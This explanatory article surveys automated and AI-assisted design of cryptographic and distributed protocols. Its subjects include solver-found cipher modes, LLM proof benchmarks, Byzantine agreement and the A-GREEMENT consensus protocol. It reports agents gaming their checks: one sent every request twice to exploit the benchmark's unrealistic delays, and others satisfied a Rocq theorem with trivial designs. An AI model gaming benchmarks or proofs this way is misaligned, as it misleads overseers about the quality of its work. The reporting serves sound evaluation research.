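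Tiwari and colleagues instead had a solver find the decryption program along with the encryption program. They therefore had to choose a concrete function for F, and used one that rotates blocks of only five bits by two places. A poorly chosen function could make the solver accept a mode that cannot be decrypted with a real cipher. In *Look for the Proof to Find the Program* (2017), Gascón, Tiwari and colleagues returned to the rule-based check and wrote it as constraints for the solver, so that one search finds the mode, its labels and the argument that it can be decrypted. The time to find well-known modes fell from about 100 seconds to about one second. On an ordinary laptop, the tool found hundreds of correct modes in less than five minutes.

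### A test with no wrong rejections

A mode without a labelling may still be secure. Roy's *Characterizing and Synthesizing CPA-Secure Block Cipher Modes* notes that earlier tests missed some secure modes, and gives a test that is sound and complete for modes that pass a single value from block to block, so any such mode it rejects is insecure. The test applies to modes that combine cipher calls with linear operations, such as XOR, and runs in polynomial time.

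*A Complete Characterization of Security for Linicrypt Block Cipher Modes* (2022) proves a surprising fact about this class. A mode is secure if and only if it is secure against an attacker who only ever asks for encryptions of zeros. With zeros for the message, CBC becomes

c1 = F(c0), c2 = F(c1), and so on

Two other standard modes, CFB and OFB, turn into the same chain, so the three are secure for the same reason. ECB turns into F(0), F(0), F(0), which can be told apart from random bits because the blocks repeat.

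*Linicrypt in the Ideal Cipher Model* (2024) gives an efficient algebraic test of the same kind for hash functions built from block ciphers. The test checks, for example, whether an attacker can find two inputs with the same hash.

### Protection against tampering

None of the tests for modes covers an attacker who changes a ciphertext. CBC passes them all, but flipping a bit of c0 flips the same bit of the first message block, and the receiver can't detect the change. Authenticated encryption prevents this, but its security argument is more complicated.

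To make the problem manageable, Hoang, Katz and Malozemoff (2015), in *Automated Analysis and Synthesis of Authenticated Encryption Schemes*, chose a class of schemes small enough for automated reasoning but broad enough to include several known designs. Their program generated thousands of schemes with proofs, some new and others variants of known designs such as OCB and CCM. They implemented two of the new schemes and found their speed competitive with the best existing ones. Besides speed, they mention avoiding patents as a reason to want more schemes, and a generator can supply an alternative when the obvious design is patented.

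The OCB2 forgery, published three years later, shows how much such a proof depends on its starting assumptions. A generator that assumes an ideal cipher as a building block can prove thousands of schemes secure without checking the masks, so someone still has to prove that the real cipher meets the conditions under which each scheme uses it.

### From one message to a protocol

ShannonProver took five hours to prove one authenticated encryption scheme secure, while the tool of Gascón and colleagues can find a mode and its proof in about a second. The second tool is faster because it only has to apply a simple test. People had already chosen a language with only a few operations, fixed one security goal, and proved that any scheme in the language that passes the test meets that goal.

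Gascón and colleagues also tried their approach on exchanges between several parties. In one problem, Alice has a secret number a and Bob has b. They want to end up with two numbers that add up to ab, without revealing their inputs to each other or to Carol, who helps them. The tool found this protocol in about 50 seconds, from roughly 20 trillion possibilities:

1. Carol picks random numbers x, y and r. She sends x and r to Alice, and y and r − xy to Bob.
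2. Alice sends a − x to Bob.
3. Bob keeps (a − x)b + (r − xy) and sends y + b to Alice.
4. Alice keeps (y + b)x − r.

The two results add up to ab because everything else cancels. Bob sees only a − x, which looks random to him, and Alice sees only y + b. Gascón and colleagues hadn't known this protocol and had expected it to need a fourth random number.

But the security goal here is much weaker than those in the rest of this field. It assumes that all three parties follow the rules and that none of them share what they know. If Carol told Bob x, he could work out a, and so could an eavesdropper who saw every message. If Carol reuses her numbers in a second session, Bob can subtract a − x from a′ − x and learn how much Alice's input has changed.

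The tool had no sound test for oblivious transfer, in which a sender has two messages and a chooser receives one of them. The sender must not learn which one, and the chooser must not learn the other. Gascón and colleagues couldn't express the full security requirement, so they used conditions that rule out many insecure protocols but perhaps not all. The tool found two protocols that were already known. The researchers recommend checking any result in a tool such as EasyCrypt, but this brings back the slow step that the method was supposed to remove.

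Even CBC's certificate can fail once the mode is part of a protocol. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses the whole message before he sees any of the ciphertext. In TLS 1.0, the last ciphertext block of one record served as the starting value for the next, so he could see that value before choosing what came next. Suppose he has seen c = F(v ⊕ m) for a secret block m, and he knows both v and the next starting value w. To test a guess g, he gets the browser to encrypt w ⊕ v ⊕ g. The browser computes

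F(w ⊕ w ⊕ v ⊕ g) = F(v ⊕ g)

which equals c exactly when g = m. Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated a practical attack of this kind, called BEAST, in 2011. The graph for CBC is the same in both cases, and so are its labels. Some symbolic work on modes does allow the attacker to adapt in this way, but *Some Unification Problems Arising From Symbolic* notes that sound and complete tests get harder to prove as the attacker gains power and the operations obey more equations.

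In a protocol for authentication or key exchange, the attacker has even more freedom, because he can choose every incoming message and deliver it to any session. Lowe's attack shows how a local test can miss the resulting flaws. Alice sends Nb only under the key of the party she is talking to, and Bob sends it only under Alice's key, so both programs would satisfy a rule that only forbids sending secrets unencrypted. The labels would have to record who may know each nonce.

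Stolen keys cause a different problem. The labels for a mode never change because the key stays secret throughout the game, but in a key exchange, a value that looks random may stop looking random once the attacker steals a long-term key. A local rule for forward secrecy would have to account for events after the program finishes.

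## What happens when a language model is asked to design a protocol?

A language model can propose a protocol with any feature that people have written about, including the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the error handling that APG's grammar left out. But unless somebody connects the model to a checker, the only test of its design is human or machine opinion. An early experiment with ChatGPT produced a protocol with a fatal flaw. By 2026, experts were using much stronger models to refine parts of new protocols and draft some of the proofs.

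### A flawed protocol for connected devices

Door locks, sensors and electricity meters have to authenticate each other with little computing power and nobody to type a password. In an early test described in *IoT Security*, researchers used interactive questioning to get ChatGPT to design an authentication protocol for such devices. They analysed the protocol's security and found a flaw they call fatal.

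Their improved version goes well beyond adding a name to a message, which was enough to repair the Needham–Schroeder protocol. It is identity-based, meaning that a device's name serves as its public key, and it uses a bilinear pairing. A pairing e combines two points on a suitable curve in such a way that

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

A textbook example shows why this is useful for small devices. A central authority picks a master secret s and turns each device's name into a point, P for the lock and Q for the phone that opens it. It gives the lock the secret key sP and the phone sQ. The lock computes e(sP, Q) and the phone computes e(P, sQ), and both get e(P, Q)^s. They now share a key without exchanging certificates, and could use it in a three-message protocol like APG's.

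However, the authority can compute every such key, and so can anyone who steals s. This kind of repair changes whom the devices must trust, which may not suit the network's owner.

The researchers report that their version is more secure, efficient and practical than ChatGPT's. They also suggest feeding the results back to ChatGPT to improve its designs. Their test shows that a model of that time could produce a fatally flawed protocol, but not how often it did so. Different questions might also have led to a different design. Today's models are far stronger, so the result is a poor guide to what they would produce.

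### A correct construction without a proof

Finding a construction that works can be much easier than proving that it works. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 30 proof problems that came from university cryptography courses and had not appeared online. The problems concern encryption and its foundations rather than protocols, but solving them requires the same kind of reduction as a computational proof of a protocol.

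One task is about one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A hardcore bit of such a function is one bit of information about the input that nobody can predict from the output much better than by guessing. The task is to show that no single rule h gives a hardcore bit for every one-way function.

The construction takes one line. Start with any one-way function g and define

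f(x) = g(x) ‖ h(x)

Since f publishes h(x), that bit is no longer hard to predict. The remaining step is to prove that f is still one-way. Suppose a program reverses f with probability p. Appending a random bit to g(x) and running the program on the result reverses g with probability at least p/2, because the bit is right half the time. If p isn't negligible, neither is p/2, which contradicts the assumption that g is one-way.

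The marking scheme gives two points for the construction, two for proving that f is one-way, and one for showing that h fails. An answer could therefore earn three of the five points with no argument that the new function is secure.

Each model attempted all 30 problems three times, and Wang and colleagues counted the best run. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% and OpenAI's o3, at high effort, scored 82.9%, but nine of the 17 models scored below 60%. Human experts averaged 94.0%. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the best models match or even surpass experts on routine proofs. That is generous, since the top model scored almost nine points below the expert average. Two newer models graded the answers using the experts' marking schemes and reference solutions. On a sample of 306 answers, their scores correlated closely with those of human graders (0.90).

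Some of the failed proofs left out essential details. Others looked correct at first but had a critical flaw that graders could easily miss. Wang and colleagues think the models may have been imitating the language of proofs without understanding terms such as "one-way function". For a protocol designer, a convincing false proof can be worse than no proof, because an expert has to spend time checking it and may end up believing it.

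A designer also needs to find attacks, and here the gap was wider. Wang and colleagues gave the models 150 challenges from hacking competitions, most of which supply a flawed encryption program and its output and ask for the hidden message. One program encrypts the same message m twice with RSA, using the same modulus n but different exponents, 71 and 101. The attacker therefore has m^71 and m^101, both modulo n. Because

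37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1

he can raise the first number to the power 37, divide by the second raised to the power 26, and get m. This is a well-known weakness, and o3 recognised it and wrote a script to exploit it.

Models did much worse when the attack needed more advanced mathematics or careful analysis of an unfamiliar program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 56% of the challenges with three attempts at each, while experts solved 81.2% of the 100 they tried. A designer who relied on one of these models to attack their own protocol would probably have caught the familiar mistakes and missed many others. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a baseline for judging later progress rather than a measure of current ability.

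### Reaching agreement with dishonest members

Newer models have contributed to research on Byzantine agreement, in which n parties, some of them dishonest, exchange messages so that all the honest ones end up with the same value. If the honest parties all start with the same value, they must keep it. A dishonest party can tell Alice one thing and Bob another, which a crashed machine can't do, so protocols for this problem are security protocols. In the synchronous version, messages between honest parties always arrive on time and unaltered, so the attacker has less control over the network than in the Dolev-Yao model.

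*Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) reduces the number of bits such a protocol sends when up to t of its n parties are dishonest, for any t below n/2. A party can prove that a value is acceptable by collecting t + 1 signed votes for it, since at least one of them must come from an honest party. This collection of votes, called a certificate, can contain more than n/2 signatures, so if all n parties send one to everybody else, the number of bits grows with n³.

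Threshold signatures can compress the certificate to the size of one signature. Protocols that use them need only about n² bits, which is the minimum for a deterministic protocol. But a trusted dealer has to hand out the keys, or the parties have to run another complex protocol to create them. Dufay and Wattenhofer wanted a protocol that uses only ordinary signatures. The known ones needed about n³ bits with this many dishonest parties, while theirs needs about n^2.303. Doubling the number of parties therefore multiplies the traffic by about five instead of eight.

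In the first stage, the parties vote and try to build certificates. A party that can't collect t + 1 votes for either value learns that the honest parties disagree, because if they agreed, their votes alone would have been enough. Both values are then acceptable, so it votes for "either" in the next round. Dishonest parties can try to prevent certificates by staying silent, but in a synchronous network the honest parties can detect the silence and sign accusations against them.

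Accusations can take the place of missing votes. Suppose there are five parties, at most two of them dishonest, and a certificate for the value 0 contains:

- a vote for 0 from party 1
- a vote for "either" from party 2
- an accusation by party 3 against party 4

An honest party never accuses another honest party, so either 3 or 4 is dishonest. At most one other party can be dishonest, so 1 or 2 must be honest. In both cases, 0 is acceptable.

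The second stage has to get one certificate to everybody. The protocol divides the parties into m groups, and each group tries to agree on a certificate, partly by running the same protocol on a smaller scale. At least one group has an honest majority, and once its honest members agree, they can send the certificate to everybody in small coded pieces.

Dufay and Wattenhofer used OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra to refine ideas in two sections of the paper, both about this second stage, and based their proofs of two theorems on its drafts. One section describes how to merge small sets of parties into larger ones while tracking who knows a valid certificate. The rule is that at least half of the members who don't know the certificate are dishonest. So if the merged set has an honest majority, most of the members who know the certificate are honest.

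The other section is about reducing the number of broadcasts that need a separate check, because each check takes another resource-intensive run of the agreement protocol. The protocol in this section sends b broadcasts by a method that uses fewer resources but can fail when a whole committee is dishonest, then checks all b in a single run of the agreement protocol.

The exponent comes from balancing these costs. Leaving out signature length, logarithmic factors and some smaller terms, each party's cost B(n) is about

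nm + nb²/m + (n/(mb)) · B(n/m)

where B(n/m) is the cost of running the protocol in a group of n/m parties. Set b and m both to n^x and suppose that B(n) is n^(1+x). The first two terms are then n^(1+x), and the last is n^(2−2x−x²). They are equal when

x² + 3x − 1 = 0

which gives x = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303. Multiplying the cost per party by n gives the total of n^2.303.

According to Dufay and Wattenhofer, a simpler version in which each party broadcasts its certificate by a standard method would already have needed fewer than n³ bits. The overall plan therefore didn't depend on the parts that Astra helped refine, although the final exponent does. They don't separate Astra's suggestions from their own, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from Astra.

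A model contributed more to one step of a theoretical paper, *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (2026). The paper studies how many rounds of messages agreement takes when the attacker can see everything and choose whom to corrupt as the protocol runs. The author gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra three earlier works, and after about two hours it returned a candidate proof of what became a lemma in the paper. The author and the model also produced the first draft of the lemma's statement together, then edited and simplified the text over many iterations.

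EasyCrypt rejects any invalid step that ShannonProver's agents propose, but an error in a pen-and-paper proof remains until somebody notices it. Dufay and Wattenhofer's protocol calls itself on smaller groups, so a mistake about one group could affect the whole result.

### Results about the problems behind encryption

Models have also produced cryptographic results other than designs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results found by an internal version of Astra, including one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems in Quantum Complexity*, the model strengthened the evidence that finding the grid point closest to a given target is hard. It did this with a direct reduction from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in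 computer science.

Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on related lattice problems. However, an encryption scheme needs the instances it generates at random to be hard, and a reduction from 3SAT shows only that some instances are. The result adds to knowledge about lattices but does not provide a new primitive or protocol. The model also wrote each of the ten arguments in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, which makes the proof easier to trust than one that exists only on paper.

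### When a model reviews the proof

Models can also look for errors in pen-and-paper proofs. In *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Mohnblatt (2026) describes a case that began with a paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. They had announced a new way to build a SNARG, a short proof that a computation is correct, which anybody can check without asking the prover questions. Their construction relied on learning with errors, a well-studied lattice assumption. Earlier constructions relied on an idealised model such as random oracles, on an assumption that nobody can test by computation, or on tools too impractical to implement.

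Other cryptographers celebrated the result, but within days Guan announced that the paper had a bug and that neither author knew how to fix it. Google's Gemini had found the bug after being prompted to review the paper, criticise its own review, and repeat both steps once. Guan and the coauthor later withdrew the main claim and kept the rest.

For comparison, the gap in the OCB2 proof went unnoticed for 14 years. A cheap review that finds such a gap within days is valuable even if it also raises irrelevant objections, as Gemini did. But one success can't show how reliable the method is. Mohnblatt asks whether it would work on a large sample of papers and how often it would report errors that don't exist. (His company, ZKSecurity, offers a code-auditing tool that uses a similar method, so he has a commercial interest in it.)

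ZKSecurity's tests suggest that reviews work better when a different agent or model does them, though Mohnblatt says nobody knows why, or even whether the effect is real. If it is real, asking a model to approve its own protocol is a weak test. A mistaken belief that led to a flaw in the protocol could also lead the model to overlook it.

### Success rates when nobody counts the failures

Published protocols designed with a language model's help don't show how often the model succeeds. Ten good protocols could come from ten requests, a 100% success rate, or from a thousand, a 1% success rate, and the published papers could look the same in both cases. Dufay and Wattenhofer disclose which sections and proofs the model helped with, but they don't count the suggestions they rejected. OpenAI estimates that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, but this is likewise a price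 for successes, and a designer would also need to know the chance of getting no solution.

Published failures can also mislead, because researchers who want to present a repair need a broken protocol. The ChatGPT study might never have been published if the model's design had been sound.

Repeated attempts make the numbers even harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. That is useful if somebody can recognise the correct answer. In a hacking challenge, finding the hidden message proves that the attack worked, but a protocol contains nothing to show that it is secure.

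Suppose a model writes 1,000 protocols, of which 10 are secure, and a reviewer accepts all the secure ones but also 5% of the flawed ones. About 60 designs pass, and 50 of them are flawed. APG could work with a far lower success rate because it used Athena to check its candidates. A human reviewer judging many plausible proofs is much more likely to accept a flawed design.

In a fairer test, the organisers would publish every attempt on a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten problems in a research-level mathematics challenge, and it shared the model's attempts. For protocols, the organisers could fix the specifications in advance and have the same experts review every design. They should also include some impossible requests, such as Byzantine agreement among three parties, one of them dishonest, with no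 signatures or other setup. No protocol can do this, so any design the model returned would be wrong, however good its proof looked.

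## Do agents design better protocols when a checker tests their work?

Agents do much better when a checker shows them exactly where an attempt fails, at least on systems that must keep working despite crashes and delays. The most ambitious design so far is A-GREEMENT, a consensus protocol that researchers at EPFL in Lausanne presented in October 2026. Consensus protocols keep copies of a database in agreement when machines crash or messages arrive late. A-GREEMENT is designed to handle these failures rather than attacks, so its success is only indirect evidence about security protocols.

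### Fast reads and fast writes

In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) wanted a protocol for database copies (replicas) in different parts of the world. A user should be able to read a value from one nearby replica and complete a write in one round trip to a majority of replicas. The replicas together must also be linearizable, meaning that they give the answers a single copy would give. For example, if Alice's write has finished, Bob's next read must return her value or a later one.

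These aims conflict. Suppose there are five replicas, and a write is complete once any three have accepted it. Bob can't safely read from one replica, because it may be one of the two that missed the write. A-GREEMENT therefore gives some replicas a lease, which is temporary permission from a majority to answer reads alone. A write is then complete only when a majority and every replica that answers reads for that item have accepted it. Giving another replica a lease makes reads faster for the users near it but can make writes slower for everybody.

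How a write proceeds depends on how popular the item is:

- For the most popular items, one replica near the readers can withhold its vote until a majority and all the other reading replicas have accepted the write. Nobody can complete the write without this vote, so the replica can safely keep giving out the old value in the meantime.
- For ordinary items, the replicas send their votes directly to the user who is writing, which saves a step.
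- For rarely used items, the user bypasses the leader, the replica that normally puts writes in order, and contacts a fixed majority. The leader steps in only if two writes collide.

Most of these mechanisms come from published protocols. The leases come from Paxos Quorum Leases, the withheld vote extends an idea in Bodega, and the route for rarely used items resembles SwiftPaxos. The agent adapted the mechanisms to work together and wrote a planner that assigns roles to replicas based on measured delays and a sample of the traffic.

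### The harness

A harness is the software that gives a model information and tools and returns the results of its actions. Burgelin and colleagues added their own harness for consensus research to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran the model GPT-6.1 Sol.

Its knowledge base explains 24 concepts with examples from 22 papers and gives the conditions under which each mechanism is safe. A model drafted the notes, and the researchers corrected them against the papers. A code skeleton handles networking, clients and storage, so the agent writes only what is specific to its protocol. Any part the agent hasn't written yet returns an error, because a silent default could give a half-finished candidate a good score.

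The benchmark imitates the delays between 35 cloud regions, with 5, 9 or 13 replicas. Candidates that are fast enough then face a fault test, which kills replicas until a bare majority is left. The system must get back to 90% of its earlier throughput. The last component is a framework for the proof checker Lean. It includes a definition of linearizability and finished proofs about older protocols, which the agent can reuse.

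In each round, the agent picks an existing version, guesses what is slowing it down, and designs a change. It then implements the change, measures it, and records what it learned for later rounds.

### Twenty rounds for about $200

Ten of the 20 rounds ended before the agent had implemented anything. In round 3, for example, it measured the existing protocol and found that the delay it had hoped to remove didn't occur. In round 5, even an optimistic estimate of the saving was too small to justify continuing. These two rounds still used 7.4 million tokens in total. The final version, from round 14, combined new rules for completing writes with an idea from the rejected round 13, which was to send a read to two replicas and use the first valid answer. It passed all 27 fault tests.

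The whole process took about 24 hours and 778 million tokens, and cost an estimated $199. Formalizing the final protocol and proving it safe accounted for 710 million of those tokens, or 91%. To save resources, the agent did this in Lean only once, after the search had finished, so speed measurements and fault tests guided the design. A-GREEMENT shows that agents can make good use of measurements, but not whether feedback from a proof checker leads to better designs.

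The table gives response times in milliseconds, averaged over six deployments with 5 or 9 replicas. The "slowest 1%" rows give the time within which 99% of requests finished.

| Traffic | Measure | A-GREEMENT | SwiftPaxos | Bodega |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% writes | Mean | 101.0 | 115.1 | 144.9 |
| 50% writes | Slowest 1% | 186.3 | 163.7 | 262.8 |
| 5% writes | Mean | 46.2 | 115.1 | 69.3 |
| 5% writes | Slowest 1% | 169.2 | 163.7 | 242.1 |
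| Reads only | Mean | 34.0 | 115.1 | 34.0 |
| Reads only | Slowest 1% | 56.3 | 163.5 | 56.3 |

A-GREEMENT's mean latency is 12.2% lower than the best alternative's when half the requests are writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% are. Its gain over SwiftPaxos comes entirely from faster reads. With 50% writes, A-GREEMENT averages 57 ms for reads and 145 ms for writes, while SwiftPaxos averages 115 ms for both. The slower writes also make A-GREEMENT's slowest requests 13.8% slower than SwiftPaxos's. SwiftPaxos might be better for an application that mostly writes, or where the worst delays matter more than the average.

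### How much did the harness help?

Burgelin and colleagues also ran the same model for 20 rounds in Codex without their harness, starting from the SwiftPaxos code. The best candidate had a mean response time of 180 ms, about 8% lower than the 196 ms for SwiftPaxos in the same test. Its slowest requests improved by less than 3%. Most of the progress came in the first two rounds, from well-known optimizations. After that, the agent mainly tried small engineering changes, such as batching and caching. It also rewrote the entire protocol in every round, and candidates from rounds 3 to 14 had bugs that could stop the service even when a majority of replicas had survived.

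The researchers don't present this as a controlled comparison. The agent without the harness had no prepared notes, and its code base lacked both Bodega and Paxos Quorum Leases, the two protocols closest to A-GREEMENT. It could look for them, but the other agent already had notes on Bodega and a working version of it in the code base. The difference could therefore come from the notes, the code base, the tests or luck. Separating these would take several runs with one component removed at a time.

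A trial of SkySynth, another group's test-driven system for building software with agents, went worse. The researchers stopped it after 11.5 hours and 486 million tokens, when it was still repairing its first candidate. It had produced tests and detailed records of what went wrong, so plenty of feedback doesn't guarantee progress.

### A shortcut in the benchmark

The benchmark added a random delay to each message independently. The agent found that it could send every request twice, over two connections to the same machine, and use whichever copy arrived first. If the random part of the delay is spread evenly between 20 ms early and 20 ms late, the first of two copies arrives 6.7 ms earlier on average than a single copy would. On a real network, two messages sent together along the same route usually meet the same delay, so most of this gain would disappear.

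Before the final evaluation, Burgelin and colleagues removed the agent's trick of sending a request twice, which exploited the benchmark's unrealistic delays. Someone who knew how networks behave had to read the code to find it. The team had already told the agent that they would test its work on hidden workloads, which discouraged it from hard-coding answers to the benchmark. But the hidden tests didn't prevent this trick, because they generated delays in the same unrealistic way. Lean wouldn't have caught it either, since sending a request twice is safe.

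People also removed a flaw that A-GREEMENT had inherited from Bodega. They left some inefficiencies to keep the protocol close to the agent's design. For instance, after certain failures, the protocol needlessly and permanently stops using its fast route for rarely used items.

### The proof and four flaws in older protocols

The Lean proof shows that A-GREEMENT is linearizable in every execution the model allows, whatever the order of messages and crashes. Linearizability is a safety property, which means that no user ever gets a wrong answer. It doesn't guarantee liveness, which means that users eventually get an answer, because a database that never replies is also linearizable. The evidence for liveness comes from nine experimental runs with five replicas. In each run, the researchers crashed two replicas one after the other, and throughput recovered to at least 90% within about three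 seconds.

The proof also applies to a model of the protocol, not to the 8,300 lines of code that the benchmark measured. A human expert had to check that the model matches the code.

While building its library of proofs about older protocols, the agent found four flaws in published work. Two are in EPaxos Revisited, which speeds up an older protocol by letting a replica skip commands that seem to belong later in the order. In the first flaw, the replica relies on information that can still change. In the second, skipping a command makes the replica miss a third one that should have come first. Both flaws can lead two replicas to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders.

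The other two are in Bodega. With one of its optional features, a user can read a new value from one replica and then find no value at all at the leader, which hasn't yet confirmed the write. One of the researchers had already noticed this flaw, but the agent found it without a hint. The last flaw is in how Bodega's client program retries a write:

1. Alice sets x to 1. The write takes effect, but the reply is late.
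2. Bob reads 1 and then sets x to 2.
3. Alice's program gives up waiting and sends her write again under a new identifier.
4. The database takes this for a new write and sets x back to 1.

The mistake occurs even though nothing has crashed and every replica agrees on the order of the writes. One late reply is enough to cause it, and an attacker who controls the network could delay a reply at any time. The mistake resembles a freshness failure in a security protocol, because the database cannot distinguish an old request from a new one.

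### Proofs that guide the design

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of direct evidence about feedback from a proof checker. In it, agents build replicated databases from a formal specification, writing the program and its proof together for the proof checker Rocq. The seven specifications describe weaker guarantees than linearizability. One requires only that users always see their own earlier writes.

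An agent can leave any function or lemma as a placeholder, and Rocq still checks whether the rest fits together. This can expose a bad design before the agent has finished it. If the agent gets stuck on one proof, a second agent suggests helper lemmas. If the whole approach seems hopeless, the second agent starts again with a different design.

This happened with a specification from Chapar, an earlier verified database. The system's first attempt stored a replica's entire state as one object, so every proof had to cover all the items and messages at once. The system then revised the design to give each item its own small table, which split the proof into one easy case per item. It finished in 10 hours for $148, while human experts had needed 9 to 12 months for the original.

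The system solved all seven specifications, averaging 6.8 hours and $106 per specification. Two ordinary coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, each solved two under the same budget. They tended to write the program first and try to prove it afterwards, when the design was hard to change.

Agarwal and colleagues then removed one component at a time. With three runs for each of the seven specifications, the totals are:

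| Version of the system | Successful runs out of 21 |
|---|---:|
| Complete | 20 |
| No restarts with a new design | 8 |
| No final audit | 7 |
| No suggested helper lemmas | 5 |
| Program and proof not developed together | 4 |
| Rocq reports only "accepted" or "rejected" | 1 |

In the last version, Rocq checked proofs just as strictly and the agent still saw whether each step had passed, but not what remained to be proved, which assumptions were available or where the attempt had failed. The number of successful runs fell from 20 to one. On a separate set of 189 small programming tasks, the number solved fell less sharply, from 176 to 110, so detailed feedback seems to matter most on large designs.

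The audit was necessary because agents sometimes satisfied the theorem without building anything useful. One agent wrote a database in which the test for applying a write was always false. Rocq accepted the proof because the theorem was trivially true for that design. The audit rejects such designs, much as a Tamarin user adds a lemma to check that the protocol can be completed.

These experiments fixed the guarantee in advance and had agents look for a data layout and a proof. Burgelin and colleagues point out that the experiments didn't require new protocol mechanisms and that the specifications don't cover recovery after a crash.

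A checker can also intervene while the model is still writing. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes Syntropy, which produces variations on an existing communication protocol. A variation is valid if it can replace the original without causing a deadlock, where each party waits for another. For example, a server that collects updates from two clients may accept them in either order, but the system can get stuck if the server stops accepting one client's updates and nobody tells that client.

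At each step, Syntropy discards partial answers that can't lead to a valid variation, and the finished ones go through a stricter check. With one small model trained for the task, this raised the share of valid answers from 60.4% to 99.2% but used about three times as many tokens. Part of that improvement is automatic, because Li and colleagues filter the answers with much the same method they use to score them, so few invalid ones could remain. The result shows that filtering is practical, but not that the model learned anything from the checker.

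### Language models against systematic search

Before language models, programs such as APG found protocols by trying possibilities one by one. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared a modern program of this kind, PolySemist, with two language models on 171 protocol sketches, each with one or two steps left partly blank. For example, a sketch might omit the condition under which a machine may vote for a new leader. The solver had to fill the blanks from a fixed list of building blocks so that a checker found no violation.

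| | PolySemist | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts per task | many | 1 | many |
| Tasks solved | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Share solved | 82% | 80% | 60% |
| Mean time when successful | 71 s | 102 s | 35 s |

Qwen here is a 32-billion-parameter open model from 2024. Its average time looks impressive because it leaves out the failures, each of which used up the full 10 minutes. With those failures included, Qwen ran for about 12.5 hours in total and PolySemist for about 8. PolySemist also ran on a laptop processor, while Qwen needed an expensive graphics card.

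The models received no feedback in this experiment. When a solution failed, the program sent Qwen the same request again without mentioning the failure, and only 7,326 of Qwen's 16,824 answers were distinct. PolySemist, by contrast, uses each counterexample to rule out further candidates. GPT-5 failed on 35 tasks, and on 33 of them the checker had a counterexample that the model never saw. The experiment therefore compared a search that uses feedback with models that had none, and GPT-5 still came within four tasks of the lead. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the restriction to fixed building blocks, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

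The two approaches also fail on different tasks. The language models solved 17 that PolySemist couldn't, and PolySemist solved 16 that neither model could. Running both models and PolySemist would have solved 157 of the 171 tasks. GPT-5 cost only about $20 of the total, so there is little reason not to use both approaches.

Inventing a whole protocol is much harder than filling in a blank. Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to do it without a language model in *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*. Their program, GGMS, treats design as a game in which one player chooses the protocol's rules and the other chooses which machines crash and which messages get lost. GGMS learns from simulated games, as Go programs do. A checker then tries every possible pattern of crashes, and any pattern that breaks the protocol comes up more often in later games.

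Ordinary game-playing methods struggle here because there are many correct protocols, and a mixture of them fails. For example, one protocol might use the internal signal "a" for "I want to commit" while another uses "b". Where GGMS is unsure, it therefore picks one option and keeps it, continues learning, and goes back if it reaches a dead end.

One of its results is a protocol for atomic commit, in which several machines must all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. For at most one crash, it has two rounds:

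1. Every machine sends its vote to all the others. A machine that hears "commit" from everybody notes "a". If any vote is missing or says "abort", it notes "b".
2. Every machine sends its note to all the others. A machine commits if every note it receives is "a", and otherwise aborts.

Suppose Carol's machine crashes partway through the first round, so Alice receives its vote but Bob doesn't. Bob notes "b", Alice hears this in the second round, and both abort. If Carol's machine crashes in the second round instead, everybody already has the same note, so a missing note makes no difference.

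Hui and colleagues believe this protocol is new, though they call it simple. GGMS found an atomic commit protocol for four machines and two crashes in 7 of 10 runs, after about 12.5 hours on average. The ordinary method never found one. The time grows so fast with the number of machines that they expect a limit of 8 to 10. When they asked GPT and Gemini models for an atomic commit protocol, the models often failed at first and needed people to check their answers and supply counterexamples, as an automatic checker would.

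### When the opponent is malicious

GGMS's protocol fails if even one machine sends a false message. Suppose everybody votes to commit, so all the notes are "a", but in the second round Carol's machine sends "a" to Alice and "b" to Bob. Alice then commits and Bob aborts. GGMS does not cover this case because it assumes that every machine follows the same rules and sends everyone the same message.

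A-GREEMENT has similar problems. With five replicas, the majorities {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share only replica 3. That's enough if replica 3 can fail only by crashing, because it won't vote for two different values in the same place. If it can send false messages, each majority can complete a different write. Protocols that tolerate false messages often use larger groups. For example, with seven replicas, at most two of which send false messages, any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member follows the protocol.

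A-GREEMENT is fast mainly because one nearby replica can answer a read, but a dishonest replica could return any value. Users would need matching answers from several replicas, or a signed proof that the value is genuine and up to date. Either check would make the protocol slower. Adding signatures to the finished design wouldn't be enough, and the search would have to start again with different assumptions.

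The checker also has more cases to cover. In a system of four machines, a crashing machine's last message can reach any subset of the other three, including none, which gives eight cases, and then the machine is silent. A machine that can send "a", "b" or nothing to each of the others has 27 choices in every round. A program can still list those, but it can't list the unlimited messages of a Dolev–Yao attacker, so an agent would need a symbolic checker such as Tamarin to test its designs.

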